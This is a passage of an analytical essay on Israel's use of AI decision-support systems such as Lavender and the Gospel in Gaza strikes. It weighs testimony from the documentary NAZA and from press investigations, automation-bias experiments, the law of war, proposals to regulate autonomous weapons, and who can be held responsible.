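In i24NEWS's *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), a military official divides a strike into seven stages. Analysts gather intelligence, and a separate intelligence officer verifies it. Planners choose the weapon and the timing, lawyers review the plan, and an operational commander approves or rejects it. The military then checks the latest intelligence before the strike, and a separate unit reviews the outcome. The official said that everyone interviewed in the film worked at the first stage. Such a person might remember a high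 estimate of civilian deaths without knowing that planners later reduced it by changing the weapon, narrowing the target or using newer evacuation data.

Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, applies this argument to the film's most disturbing testimony. Zlochin argues that an intelligence officer who hears a baby through a microphone does not make the final decision to bomb the house, and that about 100 military lawyers were available to review strikes within hours of the 7 October attack. Zlochin also cites Sarit Zehavi, a reserve lieutenant colonel who helped develop the military's method of estimating civilian harm and says its purpose was to reduce casualties. They are right that making an estimate is not evidence of indifference, since any army that tries to follow the law has to make one, but this does not show what commanders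 did with the estimates.

The Guardian rejected the description of the witnesses, saying that they included people involved in operations and in the final approval of strikes. Maariv's *After the IDF's response* reports that the newspaper also relied on classified documents and more than 100 sources. Outsiders cannot check most of this. The military fairly complains that the film gives no dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it describes, as i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports. The military also says that the filmmakers never put their allegations to it before release. But it wrote its own response without a copy of the film, relying on public statements and a representative who had attended a screening.

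The Times investigation is a better test, because its sources included people who had helped to approve or carry out strikes. The newspaper does not say how many worked at each stage, but its findings cover much more than the first stage. Eight officers said that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. The air force was supposed to recheck its estimates but did not always do so. In November 2023 it tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last located him. He had left, and the strike killed two women. The kind of final check that the military official describes should have prevented this.

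The sources also disagree with the military about how it estimated who was inside a building. In its January 2025 reply, the military referred to "occasional reliance" on a neighbourhood's evacuation rate, but 17 soldiers and officials told the Times that officers routinely used a model based on that rate. A soldier told the Post that his unit had used similar software for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. A building turned green on the screen if the software estimated that 25 percent or less of its residents remained, and analysts could then pass it to a commander. Under that rule, a block with 100 pre-war residents would turn green with 25 people still inside. This does not contradict the military's statement that a warning is not permission to strike, because a commander still had to decide, though he would have been relying on a very rough number.

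The military says that its post-strike assessments prompted reviews of hundreds of incidents. Avni's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* reports that the military's fact-finding mechanism has examined about 150. The military says it has carried out tens of thousands of targeting missions, so even several hundred reviews would cover only a small share. Reviews of exceptional incidents also can't show how often ordinary estimates were wrong. Eleven officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count dead civilians even when it did review a strike, so it is hard to see how it could support its claim that its estimates had "high accuracy rates".

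The argument about stages is strongest against the film's claims about why commanders approved strikes, but much weaker against testimony about how analysts checked the names Lavender produced, because the analysts did that work themselves.

### The database of dead militants

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified military database that named militants and recorded which of them had died. They compared those deaths with the total death toll and calculated that about five in six of the Palestinians killed in the first 19 months of the war were civilians. The report cast doubt on the military's public claims about how many militants it had killed. Itzhak Brik, a retired Israeli general, told the reporters that the official numbers were "one big bluff", according to Common Dreams.

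Israel Hayom (2025) objected that the method counts every dead person whom the military has not matched to a name on the list as a civilian. Israel carried out thousands of strikes in which it could not identify everyone it killed, so some of the unidentified dead must have been militants. If the database missed as many dead militants as it recorded, the civilian share would fall from five in six to two in three. The method could also undercount civilians, since anyone the military had wrongly listed as a militant would be counted as one when killed. A military spokesperson said that the published numbers were wrong and did not reflect the information in the military's systems.

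Even a perfect count would show little about how often the military chose the wrong target. Suppose that 100 strikes each kill one militant, who was the intended target, and five civilians. The civilian share of deaths is then 83 percent, even though every target was correctly identified. If 10 of the 100 targets were in fact civilians, the share would rise only to 85 percent. The database also includes deaths in ground fighting, which had nothing to do with Lavender. It is therefore evidence of how many civilians died, but it cannot confirm or rule out the 10 percent error rate that Abraham's sources reported.

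## Automation bias and who answers for a strike

An officer shows automation bias if he approves a strike on a civilian mainly because Lavender has listed the man. He also shows it if he misses a problem because the software raised no alert, such as by assuming that a target is still at home because the tracking program has not reported him leaving. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it came from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

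Abraham's sources described hurried approvals, which could be a sign of automation bias. But officers also hurry when their superiors tell them to, and then the fault is in the order. Experiments can help separate the two explanations.

### Experiments on cadets and soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail, whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the researchers then gave the cadet a recommendation, attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and let the cadet change the answer. Some recommendations were wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

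In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. Those rates include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Military training may explain the difference, though the study can't prove it. The task was also much easier to check than a Lavender listing, because the cadets could see the wings and tail, whereas an officer can't tell from a man's name whether he belongs to Hamas.

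The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. That is sensible if the description is true. A check had reportedly found Lavender's lists 90 percent accurate, so an officer who trusted them may simply have believed what he was told. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with an erratic one.

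*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is the test closest to the situation in Gaza. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that more detailed information closed the gap and that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

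This seriously challenges the usual account, but the experiment measured trust in software relative to trust in people, and participants could have been too ready to approve recommendations from both. They also did not face the workload or the anger of October 2023. According to a reader's summary of the paper beneath the Schneier post, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, the mood after 7 October could have raised approvals whether the recommendation came from software or a person.

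Incentives may matter more than a general tendency to trust machines. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and the bias was much weaker among experts doing tasks like their real jobs. Israeli intelligence officers were experts, but a source in +972's Gospel report said that superiors judged target staff by how many targets they produced, which would have given them the same reason to rush as the online workers.

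### What +972's figures would imply

Abraham's anonymous sources supplied the figures of 37,000 people marked, a 10 percent error rate and 20 seconds per check. Taken together, they imply:

*37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people wrongly marked*

*37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours of checking*

Ten officers working eight-hour days could have gone through the whole list of 37,000 names in less than three days. At three minutes per name, the shortest review the Washington Post reported, the list would have taken 1,850 hours. At an hour per name, it would have taken 37,000 hours, or 37 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. A large intelligence service could have done that, but not fast enough to keep up with the first weeks of bombing.

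Checking that the target was male could catch Lavender's mistake only when it had marked a woman, for example because she was using her militant husband's phone. Since the software learned from members of all-male armed wings, most of the people it wrongly marked were probably men, and the check could not catch those mistakes.

An error rate of 10 percent among the people Lavender marked is also compatible with software that was right about nearly every civilian. If Lavender scored all 2.3 million residents and wrongly marked 3,700 of them, it was wrong about roughly one civilian in 600. Even that rate produces thousands of errors when software screens a whole population.

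These figures don't show how many people died, because a person who was marked was not necessarily struck. The 10 percent may not apply to the full 37,000.

### Whether the software or the rules did the harm

Some critics argue that the software changed how officers made decisions. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that people treat an algorithm's output as neutral and so are less inclined to question it. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software filters out competing possibilities before a commander sees them. Even a careful commander could fall into it, because he would have nothing to compare the recommendation with.

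The Times's evidence points more towards commanders. Some units accepted a Lavender listing as enough to confirm a man as a militant, while others required more. Those units had the same software, so their orders and officers probably explain the difference. The order of 7 October also allowed strikes on junior militants at home, regardless of how the army had found them. Abraham's sources say the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. If they are right, Lavender can't explain the very heavy bombing before then, although the Gospel may have helped to fill the target bank.

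Kahn and colleagues also blame the rules. They think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They rely on the Washington Post's investigation, which found longer reviews but looser checks at certain times. That does not rule out very brief checks in some units.

Ben Daniel (2026), in the +972 Magazine article *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, rejects the choice between the two explanations. He argues that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing, and that only AI could supply enough targets to carry it out while letting officers approve each strike as lawful. He retells a report from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500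 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets.

The shortage of targets was real, as both +972 and the Times reported. But in the same account, Netanyahu then said that he did not care about targets and wanted the army to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude could have bombed heavily without any software. Ben Daniel's better point is that the army's procedures required an approved target for each strike. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in such a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without these systems.

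The rules and the software multiplied each other's effects:

*civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike*

Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill two civilians each, for 200 deaths. Looser rules that raise the average to ten would bring the total to 1,000. So would software that allowed 500 strikes under the old rules. With both changes, the total is 5,000, and most of the increase comes from combining them. This supports Ben Daniel's view that the two are hard to separate, but doesn't depend on his conclusion about intent. Commanders are still responsible for both changes, since they chose the rules and decided how to use the software.

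Better software could still save lives. Shereshevsky accepts that AI may help armies tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Cox, a former military lawyer, argued in a reply to the Opinio Juris article that Israel may have used the technology to comply with the law and reduce harm to civilians. Christopher Elliott, the war crimes researcher who wrote the article, agreed that the tools could be a useful starting point if enough analysts then investigated each recommendation. However, the benefit of greater precision can disappear if it leads to many more attacks. For example, an army that halved the civilian deaths per strike but carried out four times as many strikes would kill twice as many civilians.

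Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that this danger exists even when every target is lawful. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy fighters but do not require them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find them all. Shereshevsky compares a human team that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. As possible remedies, he and Shany discuss presuming a software-assisted strike illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allowing such strikes only against important targets. Either remedy would have ruled out much of what Abraham's sources described, but it might also encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

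The practice has continued outside Gaza. Shereshevsky cites reports that decision-support systems were central to American and Israeli operations against Iran in 2026.

### What the law requires of an approval

The laws of war impose three main duties on an attacker. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and limit civilian harm. Israel has not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties in most detail, but the duties bind it as customary law.

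The law sets no minimum time for an approval. Twenty seconds might be enough if analysts had already confirmed from independent sources that a man was a fighter. If the 20-second check was the entire investigation and showed only that he was male, the approval added almost nothing to the machine's score. Elliott writes in Opinio Juris that killing someone solely on the output of a crude model would be reckless and "undeniably criminal".

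The law also requires evidence that a particular person is a lawful target, but Lavender's score measures only his resemblance to known militants, which is only a reason to investigate him. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says Lavender used positive-unlabeled learning, so it had confirmed militants to learn from but no confirmed civilians to compare them with. Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock conclude that Lavender's use led to systematic violations. Their case is strong for units that acted on a listing alone but weaker for units that did their own research.

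Even after confirming a man's identity, a commander still has to estimate who else will die to judge whether the strike is proportionate. Cox stresses that this step is separate from choosing the target. Elliott replies that another Israeli tool, Fire Factory, seems to combine parts of the two steps, which could let the people planning an attack influence the judgement about whether to attack. Cox thinks intelligence and operations staff should work closely together, because separating them would put civilians at greater risk.

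Elliott and Cox also disagree about lawyers. Elliott calculates from military announcements that Israel struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours, and guesses that ten lawyers were on duty at a time. If they had reviewed every strike, each would have had about 17 minutes per target, or about 27 minutes using the military's count of 2,687 targets in five days. Cox answers that lawyers review every strike when they can, but that the law does not require it. He is right, but an army that relies less on lawyers depends more on its commanders' judgement.

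The word "feasible" in the duty of precaution leaves room for the military's argument that the emergency limited what it could check. That argument is convincing when the target is a rocket crew about to fire, but much less so when the target is a junior militant asleep at home, whom the army could have investigated for another day.

### Whether rules on autonomous weapons apply

Most proposals define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. Lavender and the Gospel only recommend targets, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would probably not cover them, even if a person took only seconds to approve each target.

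Governments have not agreed on such a treaty. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report on its 2024–2026 talks, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Travers wrote in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (2026) that states would meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to discuss what could form the basis of a legal instrument. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, still called for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

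The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy does cover decision-support systems. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI, to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but it is not legally binding. Training would also do little for an officer who had been ordered not to check the system's output.

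### Who could be held responsible

The analyst who approves a name is the easiest person to identify but may be hard to convict. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. An analyst who honestly believed the list was reliable may have been careless without committing a war crime. The case against him would be stronger if he knew that a particular man was a civilian.

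**Commanders** had more control over the outcome. They set the civilian-risk limit, authorised the lists and decided what checks to require. A commander can be guilty of ordering an unlawful attack, or of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about. If Abraham's sources are right about the 10 percent figure, somebody senior accepted a known rate of error. A prosecutor would still have to connect that decision to particular unlawful strikes.

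The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) examines whether companies that provide AI targeting systems could be criminally liable as accomplices. Supplying a system would not be enough for liability, since the Rome Statute requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. In this case the main developers were soldiers in Unit 8200, so a prosecutor could also examine their decisions under the ordinary rules for military personnel.

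The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, and a claim against it does not depend on finding one guilty officer. That makes state responsibility a better fit for harm spread across thousands of small decisions. It can lead to reparations, but it does not punish anyone.

### Discipline and prosecution so far

Israel has not publicly prosecuted anyone over a strike that began with Lavender or the Gospel. The closest comparison is the April 2024 air attack on a World Central Kitchen convoy, which killed seven aid workers. *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026) reports that the military had mistaken people in the vehicles for armed Hamas operatives. The military removed two officers and reprimanded three others. In August 2026 it announced that it would not open a criminal investigation, because the commanders' decisions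 "did not raise reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct". The article does not connect the strike to AI, but it shows how the military treated a fatal mistake about who was a militant.

On the same day, the military opened criminal investigations into the killings of five-year-old Hind Rajab and her relatives, and of 15 paramedics. Both cases involve fire from ground troops. The Associated Press called them the first criminal investigations into troop conduct in the war, but +972 Magazine's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended* counts at least 72 earlier or separate investigations, into matters such as looting and the abuse of detainees, that bypassed the military's fact-finding mechanism.

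The +972 article, by a staff member of the Israeli rights group Yesh Din, gives the fullest figures. By the end of July 2024, the military had referred at least 1,456 incidents in Gaza to the mechanism. Two years later the mechanism had completed about 150 assessments, roughly one in ten, and only four incidents were known to have led to a criminal investigation. Its guidelines allow 30 days for a first assessment, but the five decisions announced in August took from about 18 months to nearly three years. The author counts two convictions for harming Palestinians since October 2023, one for abusing detainees and one for looting.

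Yesh Din is a critic of the system, and some serious incidents may not be crimes. The delays still matter because Israel argues that the International Criminal Court should leave these cases to Israeli courts. The Military Advocate General, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation, also heads the legal service that advises on strikes. A system focused on exceptional incidents is also poorly suited to examining a general order that made 20 civilian deaths an acceptable risk.

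The people who described the targeting process now face legal risk. Ben Kimon (2026), in *‘Blood libel’*, reports that on 14 September the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered a review of possible legal action over the film *NAZA* and an investigation into leaks of classified material, which could extend to the soldiers interviewed. On 11 October Netanyahu called for an investigation of the participants and steps to prosecute them, on suspicion of security offences and criminal defamation, according to *Netanyahu demands investigation into participants in NAZA film* (Israel National News, 2026). An army may legitimately protect its secrets, but prosecutions would make it harder to find witnesses for any inquiry into the strikes.
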